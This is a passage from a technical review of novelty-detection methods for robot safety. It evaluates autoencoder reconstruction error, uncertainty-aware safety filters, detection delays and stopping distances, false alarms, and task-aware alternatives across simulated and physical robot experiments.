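All the tests were in simulation. A robot arm pushed a pile of granules, pushed a rope, or picked up and placed a cloth. The world models were deliberately given little training data. The table shows how much each penalty weight changed the Chamfer distance between the final and intended arrangements, compared with planning without the penalty, averaged over five scenes. A minus sign means the final arrangement was closer to the intended one.

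| Weight *w* | Granules | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The main comparison uses the best weight for each task, which cuts the distance by 7%, 27% and 42%. These figures overstate the benefit in practice because a robot's engineers would have to choose the weight in advance, though a weight of 0.25 would have helped on all three tasks. Increasing the weight doesn't steadily improve the result, and one proposed explanation is that a heavy penalty outweighs the goal. Some of the variation is probably noise, since each figure comes from only five scenes. The tests measured how well the arm did its job and did not count accidents.

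Summing the errors also lets the planner trade novelty against progress. Five steps with errors of 0.02 each add up to the same penalty as four steps with zero error followed by one with an error of 0.10, although that last step may be the one that breaks something. If the reward for reaching the goal is large enough, the planner will accept either plan.

### Constraints on predicted states

A constraint removes that trade by treating any prediction above a novelty limit as a failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one into a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to trouble. They used a group of prediction networks instead of an autoencoder, and took disagreement within the group as the uncertainty *u*. Each predicted state *z* gets the margin

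margin(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is negative for known kinds of failure, ε is a conformal limit on the uncertainty, and κ is a positive constant. From these margins the filter learns a value *V*, which is negative if every available course of action ends in a known failure or in a state that the world model can't predict reliably. When the value of the next state drops to a small positive limit, a fallback policy takes over. The last step is still a switch, but it depends on where an action leads, so it can come before the robot reaches anything unfamiliar.

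Seo and colleagues also found a weakness in scoring predicted states alone, as the VAE penalty does. They trained a world model for a simulated car on data that never entered one hazardous region, then had it predict a drive into that region. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. The jump was strange, but each predicted state looked ordinary on its own. In a related test with the same simulated car, a filter recognised 56% of the unsafe states when its detector scored only the state, 87% when the same type of detector scored state and action together, and 95% with the group of networks.

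In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of 1,000 starting positions. A filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure cut the failure rate to 30%, and adding the uncertainty limit cut it to 20%, while unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. On a physical arm playing Jenga, the filter also reduced failures when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down.

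A limit on disagreement works only if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, drove a simulated car onto a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks all made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed below the limit until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one it infers from the next image. It keeps a radius *q*, based on recent distances, and judges an action by the worst value within that radius of the predicted state ẑ:

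V_cautious(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

A feedback rule sets *q* as a quantile of past errors. With the paper's settings, the quantile level rises by 0.04 when an error exceeds the radius and falls by 0.01 when it doesn't, so about one error in five should exceed the radius. A separate calibration caps the radius.

This is graded caution in the full sense. With the filter, unlike the speed limit, the same prediction error changes the robot's behavior near a hazard, where a slightly different state could mean failure, but hardly matters in open space. However, the filter needs examples of failure to learn *V*. For a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, Cao and Bansal recorded 350 successful runs and 150 failed ones.

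They then compared their filter with three others by replaying recorded action sequences on that arm in 480 runs. When they fed the world model delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing runs as theirs did. In simulated tests with similar disturbances, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter reacts to errors that have already occurred, so it offers no protection if the first bad prediction causes the failure.

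### Actions that lower the error

Maguire and colleagues went further and used the reconstruction error to choose a simulated car's actions. When their monitor raises an alarm, an emergency program controls the car's throttle, brake and steering for 30 time steps. The program looks for actions that make the view more familiar, on the premise that a familiar view is relatively safe.

The program minimises the rate at which the smoothed error rises, ė = ẽ_t − ẽ_{t−1}, because sometimes no action can reduce the error itself. If a car can't swerve around an obstacle, braking at least makes the error rise more slowly. Nothing is known beforehand about how actions affect the error, so the program learns this during the emergency by Bayesian optimisation:

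1. It tries an action and records the change in error that follows.
2. It fits a statistical model that gives, for every possible action *a*, an expected rate μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a).
3. It takes the action with the lowest μ(a) − √β·σ(a), which favors actions that look good or that it knows little about.
4. It repeats this with a smaller β, which reaches zero after about five steps, so that exploring stops quickly. Older results also count for less, because the scene keeps changing.

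Maguire and colleagues tested the program on nine simulated scenes, each with an unfamiliar stationary obstacle such as a parked car or a vending machine. At 20 km/h, the car avoided the obstacle in 71% of runs, compared with 24% when it took random actions and none when it took no action. At 30 km/h, with the emergency program triggered by hand, it avoided the obstacle in 68.8% of runs, compared with 25% for random actions.

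The result shows that the error contains usable information about which way to steer, but random actions are a very weak baseline. The monitor detected obstacles about 8 metres away on average. A car travelling at 20 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 2.6 metres, so braking hard might well have beaten 71%. Maguire and colleagues say that they weren't trying to build the best obstacle avoider, and their method could be useful where nobody knows the right response in advance. But the first few trial actions could themselves be dangerous.

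A lower error also doesn't always mean less danger. In some runs the error fell sharply because the car turned toward the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. That was a good move because all the obstacles were stationary. On a real road, the next lane may contain oncoming traffic. An ordinary oncoming car can be familiar enough to keep the error low, so the program would count a turn toward it as a success until very late.

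### Is twice the error twice the danger?

Reconstruction error measures how much of the image the autoencoder got wrong and by how much, not the risk to the robot. A bright plastic bag can add as much to the score as a bright concrete block of the same size, while a grey block on grey ground adds almost nothing. The score rises as the robot gets closer to an object, because the object covers more of the image, but this happens with the bag too.

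The scale of the score also changes from place to place. Schmid and colleagues chose the error threshold that best separated ground from vegetation at each test site, which was 0.106 for the Arroyo and 0.436 for the Mojave. A speed limit tuned on the Arroyo would make a vehicle drive very slowly across much of the Mojave.

Engineers can't tell from a high AUROC which speed limit is right for a given error, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If they replace every error by its square or its logarithm, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the speed limit changes. The rule at the start of this section sets limits of 2.0 metres per second at an error of 0.01 and 0.4 at 0.03. At an error of 0.02, linear interpolation in the error itself gives 1.2 metres per second, while interpolation in its square gives 1.4 and in its logarithm about 1.0.

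Even a single threshold can be badly placed when a detector ranks inputs well, as happened with SelfOracle's forecasting version. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports another such detector, with an AUROC of 0.954 but an F1 score of only 0.64. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of novel inputs detected.

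### What it would take to map score to risk

To turn a score into a risk, engineers need records that pair the score with what happened next, including failures. They could then estimate the probability of failure *p*(*s*, *v*) at score *s* and speed *v*, and let the robot drive at the highest speed that keeps *p* below a chosen threshold. The resulting speed limit might be constant over most of the range of scores.

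Measuring the failure rate for each band of score at each speed takes many runs. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a failure, its engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Doing this for five score bands at four speeds would take 6,000 runs, and the high-score bands are the hardest to fill because they consist of rare conditions. Most robot teams have little failure data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, for instance, calibrates only on successful runs.

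The records would also have to cover different causes of novelty. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) describes a mapping for an autonomous racing platform. The mapping combines a predictor's confidence with measurements of how abnormal the images are to produce a corrected probability that the vehicle will be safe. The paper assumes that, once those measurements are known, the type of image corruption makes little further difference to safety. This is doubtful when the only measurement is a single reconstruction error, because dim light and a fallen branch can produce the same error even though only the branch blocks the road.

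Calibrating on outcomes also requires choosing which outcome to use. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) sets a planner's safety margin from the results of 100 calibration robots. The margin controls how often the planner selects an infeasible route, averaged over all missions. The paper distinguishes this rate from the physical probability of a fall or a failed mission.

Finally, a robot that is already cautious produces misleading logs. If it slows to 0.4 metres per second whenever the error is high, it will seldom crash at high errors, and a simple fit to its logs will make high errors look safe. Engineers who then raised the speed limit would remove the caution that had prevented crashes. They can avoid this mistake by including speed in the fit, but only if the robot has sometimes driven fast through unfamiliar scenes, which is easiest to arrange in simulation or on a closed course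 with soft obstacles.

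## Does the alarm come in time on a physical robot?

An alarm comes in time only if the robot still has room to stop. In the most direct physical test, a small robot car stopped before an obstacle in 35 of 40 runs and hit it in the other five because the detector's result came too late. Most other studies with physical robots compute novelty scores but don't use them to control the robot.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

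A robot keeps moving while its software works out that something is wrong. If *t* seconds pass between the capture of an image and the moment the brakes act, a robot travelling at speed *v* covers a distance of *vt*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a*. This takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the delay is 0.8 seconds and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it travels 0.8 metres during the delay and 0.25 metres while braking, so it needs 1.05 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, it travels 1.6 metres during the delay and 1.0 metre while braking, for a total of 2.6 metres. The delay accounts for most of the distance at both speeds, so a faster detector helps more than better brakes. At the lower speed, halving the delay saves 40 centimetres, while doubling the braking rate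 saves about 12 centimetres.

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, rearrange the formula to find the longest delay that still avoids an obstacle *s* metres away:

t_max = s/v − v/(2a)

Researchers have applied autoencoder novelty detection to emergency braking in simulated cars. In an illustrative example, a robot with 1.5 metres of room to stop can tolerate a detection delay of 1.25 seconds at 1 metre per second, but only 0.25 seconds at 2 metres per second. Its detector takes 0.8 seconds, so the alarm comes in time at the lower speed but too late at the higher one.

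The time a detector needs for one image understates the real delay. If an obstacle comes into view just after the detector has started on an image, the robot has to wait for that result and then for the next one, so the delay can be almost twice as long. Smoothing adds further delay. The robot also keeps getting closer until the obstacle fills enough of the image to push the score over the threshold. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) therefore measures a monitor's reaction time from the moment the perception error begins.

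Occasional long delays matter more than the average delay. *COLA* (2023) cites reports on commercial self-driving cars travelling at 5.6 metres per second. With the average delay of 164 milliseconds, such a car can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away. With an occasional delay of 740 milliseconds, the obstacle has to be at least 8.3 metres away, because the car covers nearly all of the extra 3.3 metres before it starts to brake.

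### Forty runs toward an obstacle

Yuhas and colleagues tested whether a VAE could stop their Duckiebot in time. They defined images of a clear lane as familiar and images with an obstacle in the lane as novel. They trained the VAE first on 2,350 photographs of real roads and then on about 620 images of the test track. The novelty score was the divergence in the latent code, not the reconstruction error.

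For each run, they placed an obstacle 70 centimetres ahead of the car and let the car drive toward it. When a score exceeded the threshold, the software set the wheel speeds to zero, so the alarm really did change the robot's behaviour. They made ten runs with each of four kinds of obstacle:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped more than 60 cm away, before the risk zone | 2 |
| Stopped 20 to 60 cm away | 13 |
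| Stopped less than 20 cm away | 20 |
| Hit the obstacle | 5 |

The car stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%), but with so few runs, the true rate could be from about 74% to 95%. The median stopping distance was 14.5 centimetres.

In every run, including the five collisions, the camera captured at least one image that scored above the threshold before the car reached the obstacle. In the collisions, the detector finished processing that image only after the car had hit the obstacle. Its median time per image was 0.54 seconds, but each of the last two results before a collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds, and the two together took between 1.3 and 2.5 seconds.

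The camera delivered 30 images a second, but the detector skipped any that arrived while it was busy, so it typically scored about one in 16. Passing images and motor commands between programs took hardly any time. Yuhas and colleagues suspect the operating system caused the delay, because it was an ordinary version of Linux that doesn't guarantee when a program will run.

The car was also slow. The detector produced 288 results over the 40 runs, or about seven per run, which suggests that a run lasted around four seconds and the car moved at roughly 10 to 15 centimetres per second. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second would have covered 2.5 metres in the time the slowest pair of results took.

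### What the 80th percentile does to the result

With its 80th-percentile threshold, the detector nominally flags one clear-road image in five. A detector that flagged 20% of images at random would raise at least one alarm over seven images in 79% of runs, which makes the 87.5% less impressive.

The positions where the car stopped are better evidence. Random alarms would have stopped about eight of the 40 runs at the first image, but only two runs ended before the obstacle entered the risk zone, and 20 ended in the last 20 centimetres. The score was therefore responding to the obstacle as it grew in the image.

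The car stopped early twice in 40 stretches of about 10 centimetres, the distance it had to drive before the risk zone began. That is about one stop for every two metres of driving, a higher false-alarm rate than the count of two may suggest. It is also a poor estimate of the rate on a clear road, because the obstacle was already in view and may have caused the early alarms. Every run had an obstacle at the end, so the experiment didn't measure how far the car would get with nothing in its way.

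The true share of clear-road images flagged could also be higher than one in five. Yuhas and colleagues split the test-track images at random between training and calibration instead of setting aside whole drives for calibration, which tends to make the threshold too low. They also used the recorded scores to calculate what other thresholds would have done. A lower threshold would have stopped the car farther from the obstacle and prevented some collisions, but it would have caused more stops outside the risk zone.

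The lane follower found the white lane lines with conventional image processing, not a learned model, and steered by their angle. The experiment therefore tests whether a novelty alarm can stop a robot before it hits something, but not whether the alarm sounds when a learned driving network is about to make a mistake.

### Artificial snow

Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, repeated the idea on a newer Duckiebot with a faster computer and a version of Linux designed for more predictable timing. They dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The novelty score came from a VAE trained on the apparent motion between images of an empty track, and an alarm stopped the car. Steering was again conventional, but the alarm had a plausible safety purpose because a lane follower can mistake stray lines in heavy snow for road markings.

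The detector's response time averaged 53 milliseconds when it ran alone. When it shared the processor with the lane follower and an object detector, its response time stayed below 800 milliseconds, but could be up to 15 times as long as before. The object detector slowed down even more. Yuhas and Easwaran think the three programs used nearly all the processor time and all the memory. A detector's speed on an otherwise idle computer is therefore a poor guide to its speed on a working robot. If the detector took 800 milliseconds, a robot with the brakes in the earlier example would need the full 1.05 metres to stop from 1 metre per second.

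Yuhas and Easwaran report that the car stopped when the confetti fell. It also reached the end of a clear track without a false alarm, a test missing from the 2021 experiment. They don't say how many runs they did, so the demonstration shows that the system can work but not how often it does.

### Designing the detector and the brakes together

A novelty detector can make a robot less safe by taking computing time from the software it monitors. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, chose the settings of both together. In their design, either an object detector or a novelty detector can trigger the car's brakes. The two share one graphics processor and must finish before the next image arrives. If either misses the deadline, the system discards its unfinished work.

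They measured risk as

R = 3 · P(no braking, obstacle present) + 1 · P(braking, no obstacle)

The weights reflect the judgement that hitting something ahead is three times as bad as being struck from behind. A search program then varied the image sizes, the thresholds and the type of novelty detector. The images came from a driving simulator, with rain added afterwards, but the timings came from a physical embedded computer of the kind that small robots use:

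| Design | Images per second | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 4 | 0.634 |
| Both detectors | 3 | 0.274 |
| Both detectors | 4 | 0.210 |
| Both detectors | 5 | No workable design |

Yuhas and Easwaran describe the improvement at four images per second as a 42.3% reduction in risk. That figure is the absolute difference between the two risk values (0.423). Relative to the original risk, the reduction is about 67%.

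The best design shrank the object detector's images from 192 to 160 pixels on each side to make room for the novelty detector, and it scored novelty from the latent code. A detector based on reconstruction error did worse in every experiment because it missed too many deadlines. On a slow onboard computer, the time spent running the decoder is a serious reason not to use the standard form of the method.

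Needless braking accounts for more than half of the remaining 0.210, so it occurred on more than 10% of test images. At four images per second, that is an average of at least one needless braking signal every 2.5 seconds. Most of these signals probably came in rain, because eight of the ten rain levels counted as novel. No physical or simulated car braked in this study. The calculation also treats successive images as independent, which Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge is unrealistic.

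Shrinking the detector can also make it faster. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, removed layers and stored the weights at lower precision. For a latent-code detector of unusually bright scenes, this cut execution time by 38% while the AUROC fell by only about 1%. They evaluated it on images recorded by a Duckiebot and did no braking tests. False alarms were also a problem, since before compression the detector flagged 25% of familiar images while catching 95.5% of the bright ones.

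A robot that has time to wait can follow a fast alarm with a slower check. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a physical quadrotor drone that had to land on a red box among clutter. A fast detector, which was not an autoencoder, produced 18.8 results per second on an embedded computer, and each alarm triggered a language model to assess whether the anomaly mattered. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, the language model correctly let the landing continue. A car approaching a blind corner has no time for the slower check unless it starts braking first.

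Simulation allows a more direct test of whether an alarm is early enough. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes rerunning 85 simulated crash scenarios with full braking from the moment a monitor raised its alarm. Braking prevented 82 of the crashes, but the paper does not compare this with braking at other moments, so it is hard to say how much the timing of the alarm mattered. The monitor was not an autoencoder, but the same test would suit autoencoder alarms well because it measures avoided crashes instead of detected novelty.

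### Delays on robot arms

A robot arm in contact with a part has millimetres to spare. If it moves at 5 centimetres per second, a delay of 180 milliseconds lets it push 9 millimetres farther. Grambow and colleagues measured such delays on recordings from physical arms. Their VAE learned from normal runs only: 20 for plugging in cables, 140 for driving screws and 30 for polishing. It then scored 140 runs with staged failures, including these:

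| Task and failure | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cabling: person pushes the arm | 1.00 | 3 ms |
| Cabling: misaligned plug | 0.98 | 31 ms |
| Cabling: target has moved | 0.78 | 180 ms |
| Screwing: blocked hole | 0.96 | 39 ms |
| Screwing: hole has no thread | 0.84 | 92 ms |
| Screwing: missing screw | 0.52 | 0 ms |
| Polishing: person pushes the arm | 0.93 | 182 ms |
| Polishing: wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 0 ms |

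The delays of zero probably come from false alarms. A detector with an AUROC of 0.14 ranks most failures as more normal than the normal runs, so its best threshold probably flags nearly everything, and the alarm is already on when a failure starts. Grambow and colleagues suspect that false alarms also explain some of the other very short delays. Differences of a few milliseconds mean little, because an operator marked the start of each failure by hand and people take around 0.2 seconds to react.

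The delays are also optimistic because Grambow and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each failure using examples of that failure, which an engineer with only normal runs couldn't do. They also tried setting the threshold to the largest error in normal runs, which requires no failure data. On the cabling failures, this threshold gave F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.89, compared with 0.52 to 1.00 for the tuned thresholds. They did not measure delays with this threshold.

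Shortening the window of readings would make the score react faster, but it can destroy the signal. For the moved target, a window of 500 readings, or one second, gave an AUROC of 0.78, while windows of 50 and 100 readings gave less than 0.4.

Grambow and colleagues also ran the detector live, with an alarm stopping the arm immediately. The detector raised false alarms when the arm's starting position varied, but the researchers don't give a rate. The delays in the table come from the recordings, so they don't show whether stopping the arm would have prevented damage.

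*VARADE* (Mascolini, Gaiardelli and colleagues, 2024) found that computing time can be a much larger obstacle. The researchers recorded 390 minutes of normal work by a physical industrial arm, then had a person interfere with its movements 125 times to imitate collisions. A convolutional autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.81 but produced only 2.2 results per second on a small embedded computer. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than 20 centimetres between results. The researchers' own forecasting network reached 0.84 at 15 results per second. The programs read live sensor data, but none of them could stop the arm.

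### Damaged legs and slipping feet

Some faults, such as a lost leg, persist, so the robot's software has more time to collect evidence before choosing a new way of walking. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* covers 170 recorded trials of a physical four-legged robot that moved by pushing off with all its legs at once. The robot was intact in 70 trials and missing one leg in the other 100. The alarm threshold was the mean training error plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the researchers chose the multiple by comparing false alarms and missed faults.

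The detector flagged 99.9% of samples from the damaged robot and 15.6% from the intact one for the left front leg, and 96.9% and 17.5% for the right front leg. At 60 samples per second, an intact robot would produce about nine or ten false flags every second, so a controller would have to wait until most samples over a longer period are flagged. The researchers report that the method identifies a damaged leg in less than two minutes. That may be fast enough for a robot that has already stopped, but a robot in mid-stride can fall within a second. The researchers did all the scoring offline and left switching to a three-legged gait for future work.

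A slip leaves far less time to react. Liu and colleagues ran their slip detector live on a robot as it walked at up to 0.3 metres per second from a laboratory floor onto a lubricated vinyl sheet. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of errors on steps without slipping. Over more than 200 steps by one foot, the detector was right 85.9% of the time, against 69.3% for a method based on the foot's estimated speed. It also caught smaller slips. The 30 smallest averaged 24 millimetres, compared with 81 for the speed method.

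The 24 millimetres is how far the foot slid during the whole step, not how far it had slid when the alarm sounded. A detector that raised the alarm at the end of every slip would get the same figure, so the figure does not support Liu and colleagues' argument that a controller would have ample time to recover. The alarm was not connected to the robot's controller, so the robot walked the same way whether or not its foot slipped.

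## Why do harmless changes set off the alarm?

Harmless changes set off the alarm because reconstruction error weights every pixel equally, whether or not that part of the scene affects the robot's safety. A new wall color can therefore raise the error more than a new obstacle does.

The images from McAllister and colleagues' radio-controlled car are 64 pixels wide and 36 high. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, if walls fill 40% of an image and new paint makes the autoencoder's reconstruction of them wrong by 0.2 in every channel, the squared error of 0.04 at each wall pixel adds 0.016 to the image's average error. A traffic cone farther down the corridor that covers 40 of the 2,304 pixels adds only about 0.005, even with a squared error of 0.3 at each pixel. If engineers raise the threshold until the paint no longer triggers an alarm, the cone won't trigger one either.

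An alarm set off by the paint is a false alarm about danger, and calibrating the detector on familiar scenes can't limit how often such alarms occur. The robot needs to detect task-relevant novelty, meaning novelty in the parts of the scene that affect whether its action is safe.

The driving network may also handle a change that the autoencoder flags as unfamiliar. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitors that use only the camera image raise false alarms when they generalise differently from the network they monitor. Developers often make driving networks robust by training them on altered images. Grewal and colleagues, for example, altered 60% of their training images by flipping them, adding shadows or changing the brightness. An autoencoder trained only on the originals could well flag a shadow that the driving network handles easily. Training it on the same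 altered images should help, but only with the kinds of change the developers thought of.

### Predicting collisions from familiar-looking images

McAllister and colleagues argue that novelty should make a robot cautious only if it makes the outcome of the robot's actions uncertain. Their method uses a VAE trained on the same images as the collision predictor, but it ignores the reconstruction error. The VAE instead translates an unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking ones:

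1. The encoder turns the new image *x\** into a probability distribution over codes of 32 numbers.
2. The program draws codes from that distribution and decodes each one. The decoder has learned only from the training building, so its images resemble that building.
3. The collision predictor takes each decoded image, together with the planned steering commands, and estimates the time to a collision. If the predictor is a group of networks, the estimates also come from different members of the group.
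4. From 100 such estimates, the program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. It calls for human help if μ − βσ is less than 2 seconds, where a larger β makes the car more cautious.

In symbols, the method approximates

p(y | x\*, A) = ∫∫∫ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) p(x | z) p(z | x\*) dw dx dz

where *y* is the collision outcome, *A* the steering commands, *w* the predictor's weights, *D* the training data, *z* the code and *x* a decoded image.

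Suppose the car enters a green corridor after training in beige and grey ones. Three decoded images show the same corridor in different familiar colors, and the predicted times to collision are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 seconds. With β = 2, the mean minus two standard deviations is about 4.8 seconds, so the car keeps going. If there is an unfamiliar cone in its path, one decoded image might show a chair, another a box and the third an empty floor, with predicted times of 1.5, 2.0 and 5.5 seconds. The mean is 3 seconds, but the standard deviation is about 1.8, so the result is below zero and the car calls for help.

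The green wall would have raised the reconstruction error because the decoder repainted it. Here the repainting is useful because it gives the collision predictor an image it can use. In the real test building, the decoder often changed the floor's color or shine but kept the doors and other objects the car could hit.

The method depends on the encoder still working on unfamiliar images, although it never learned from any. If it encoded the cone as empty floor every time, the predictions would agree with one another but be wrong. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer no guarantee against it.

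The first tests were in simulation. In one, the walls and floors had new textures but the layout stayed the same. Adding the VAE improved all four kinds of collision predictor, and a rule that called for help whenever the image was novel did far worse than any of them. In another test, with unfamiliar traffic cones, the VAE improved results mainly when the car seldom called for help.

### Crashes averted in the second building

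The physical test used the recordings of the radio-controlled car, with training data from one building and test data from another. Under the novelty rule, the car would call for help when the VAE's negative log-likelihood, a score closely related to reconstruction error, exceeded a threshold. The table shows the percentage of crashes each rule would have prevented if the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, with the last row inferred rather than measured.

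| Rule for calling a human | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| One collision predictor | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| One predictor plus VAE likelihood | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| One predictor on VAE-decoded images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of predictors | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble on VAE-decoded images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |
| Calling at random (inferred) | about 50 | about 30 | about 10 |

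The choice between predicting collisions and scoring novelty made a much larger difference than the translation step. Translation raised the ensemble's result by 1.8 percentage points at 50% autonomy and lowered it by 1.2 points at 90%. It helped two other Bayesian predictors more at 50% autonomy, raising one from 82.0% to 88.9% and the other from 83.2% to 89.1%. At 90% autonomy, where the robot can call for help only a tenth of the time, it made three of the four predictors slightly worse and improved the fourth by only 0.1 points.

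Adding the likelihood score to a collision predictor cut the share of crashes averted at 80% autonomy from 64.9% to 35.5%. The same combination did no harm in the training building, so thresholds that work in one building can fail badly in another. The car can make only a fixed number of calls, so each one it makes because of a shiny floor leaves one fewer for a wall.

### Why the likelihood rule did worse than chance

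A rule that ignored the camera and called for help during a random half of the motions should avert about half of the crashes, but the likelihood rule averted 23.6%. The comparison is approximate because, as McAllister and colleagues note, each decision to stop affects several time steps. Still, the 26-point gap is too large for this to explain, and it suggests that the score tended to be lower before crashes than at other times.

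The rule did even worse in the building where the VAE was trained, so the new building can't be the whole explanation. In the training building, the rule averted 18.3% of crashes at 50% autonomy, while every collision predictor averted at least 95%. At 90% autonomy, the rule averted 2.9% and every predictor averted at least 86%.

One plausible cause is that walls are easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Just before the car hits a wall, the wall fills most of the frame, and a smooth surface has little detail for the decoder to get wrong. A long, safe corridor has doors, lamps and reflections, all of which raise the error. McAllister and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Chen, Yoon and Shao found a similar effect in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Their autoencoder, trained on street scenes, had a smaller error on images of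 a plain indoor track than on its own training images. Plotting the car's scores against its distance from the nearest wall would test the explanation directly.

The likelihood rule also ignores the steering commands. The same view of a corner may lead to a crash if the car turns left and to safety if it turns right, yet both plans get the same score. On its own, this would lower the results to chance, not below it.

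### A reply on behalf of Richter and Roy

McAllister and colleagues present the likelihood rule as the kind of method Richter and Roy proposed, but it arguably leaves out most of their system. It has neither their collision predictor nor their braking-distance fallback, only a call for help. The combined rule in the table includes a predictor, but it still ends in a call for help.

A false alarm does much less harm when the robot has a fallback. Richter and Roy's car drove 50% faster with its learned predictor than with the safe baseline. If the fallback is as fast as the baseline, needless caution over a fifth of the route makes the trip take 10% longer, and over the whole route, 50% longer. The car keeps moving, and nobody has to come and restart it. It also collects images as it drives, so after retraining, the new wall color is no longer novel. A test on fixed recordings can't measure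 these benefits, because an alarm changes neither the car's later path nor its training data.

This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't deal with the low scores before crashes. When the autoencoder rates an image as familiar, Richter and Roy's car relies on the learned predictor, so a score that drops in front of walls adds little protection there. McAllister and colleagues also found that the scores from the two buildings overlapped considerably. A car using that score would have treated much of the second building as familiar and driven through it at full speed. To settle this, someone would have to run both systems on the same physical car in an unfamiliar building and compare crashes and travel times.

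### Masking what doesn't affect the steering

Another remedy is to remove irrelevant detail before the autoencoder processes the image. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, an earlier paper by Chen, Yoon and Shao, gives the shape of clouds and the color of shop signs as examples of details that shouldn't affect a car's steering. The method uses VisualBackProp, which traces a steering network's internal activity back to the pixels that contributed most to its output. This produces a mask that is bright at those pixels, typically along the edges of the road, and dark elsewhere. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild masks instead of camera images.

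The researchers trained the detector on recordings of real street driving in Mountain View, California, and tested it on 500 held-back street images and 500 images from a model car on an indoor track. The structural similarity (SSIM) between each mask and its rebuilt version averaged about 0.7 for the street and almost 0 for the track, and the detector flagged every track image. Mean squared error on the original images separated the two groups less well.

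This shows that the masks preserve enough information to tell a street from an indoor track. But the researchers never tested a familiar road where only things like clouds or shop signs had changed, so we can't conclude from this that the detector ignores them. They also counted every alarm on the track as correct without checking whether the steering network would have made a mistake there.

In their later paper, Chen and colleagues replaced reconstruction with a second network, which receives the mask and ten numbers from inside the steering network and predicts how far the steering angle will be from the correct one. When they brightened recorded street images, the predicted error rose along with the actual error. The predicted error is closer to what a robot needs to know than reconstruction error is. But training requires the correct steering angle for every image and examples of bad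 steering, which they produced by altering images to mislead the steering network. The method therefore loses the autoencoder's main practical advantage, which is that it needs only ordinary, unlabelled data.

Looking inside the driving network doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. Stocco and colleagues built ThirdEye around attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering. The best version measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next, on the theory that a map that changes often indicates an unsure network. In their simulated tests, it predicted up to 98% of failures and balanced detections against false alarms better than SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor. The later simulated comparison by Grewal and colleagues gave a less favorable result:

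| | ThirdEye | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted, all tests | 88% | 79% |
| Alarms that preceded a failure, all tests | 24% | 60% |
| Alarms that preceded a failure, mild weather | 12% | 44% |
| Failures predicted, faulty driving network in fine weather | 95% | 57% |

ThirdEye raised about three needless alarms for every correct one, and about seven in mild weather. Some of the difference from SelfOracle comes from the thresholds, because Grewal and colleagues used each monitor's best setting, which was 5% for ThirdEye and 1% for SelfOracle. In return for the extra alarms, ThirdEye can detect a badly trained driving network even when the scene is familiar, as the last row shows. A monitor of camera images can do this only by luck.

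### Letting the robot's performance decide

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid the problem of irrelevant pixels by not scoring images at all. Their detector raises an alarm only when the robot performs worse than it should. They train the robot in a way that gives an upper limit *B* on its average cost in familiar conditions, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. The robot then attempts the task *n* times in the new setting. If its average cost *C* is above *B*, the probability of so poor a result in conditions no harder than the training ones is at most

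exp(−2n(C − B)²)

The limit *B* itself holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

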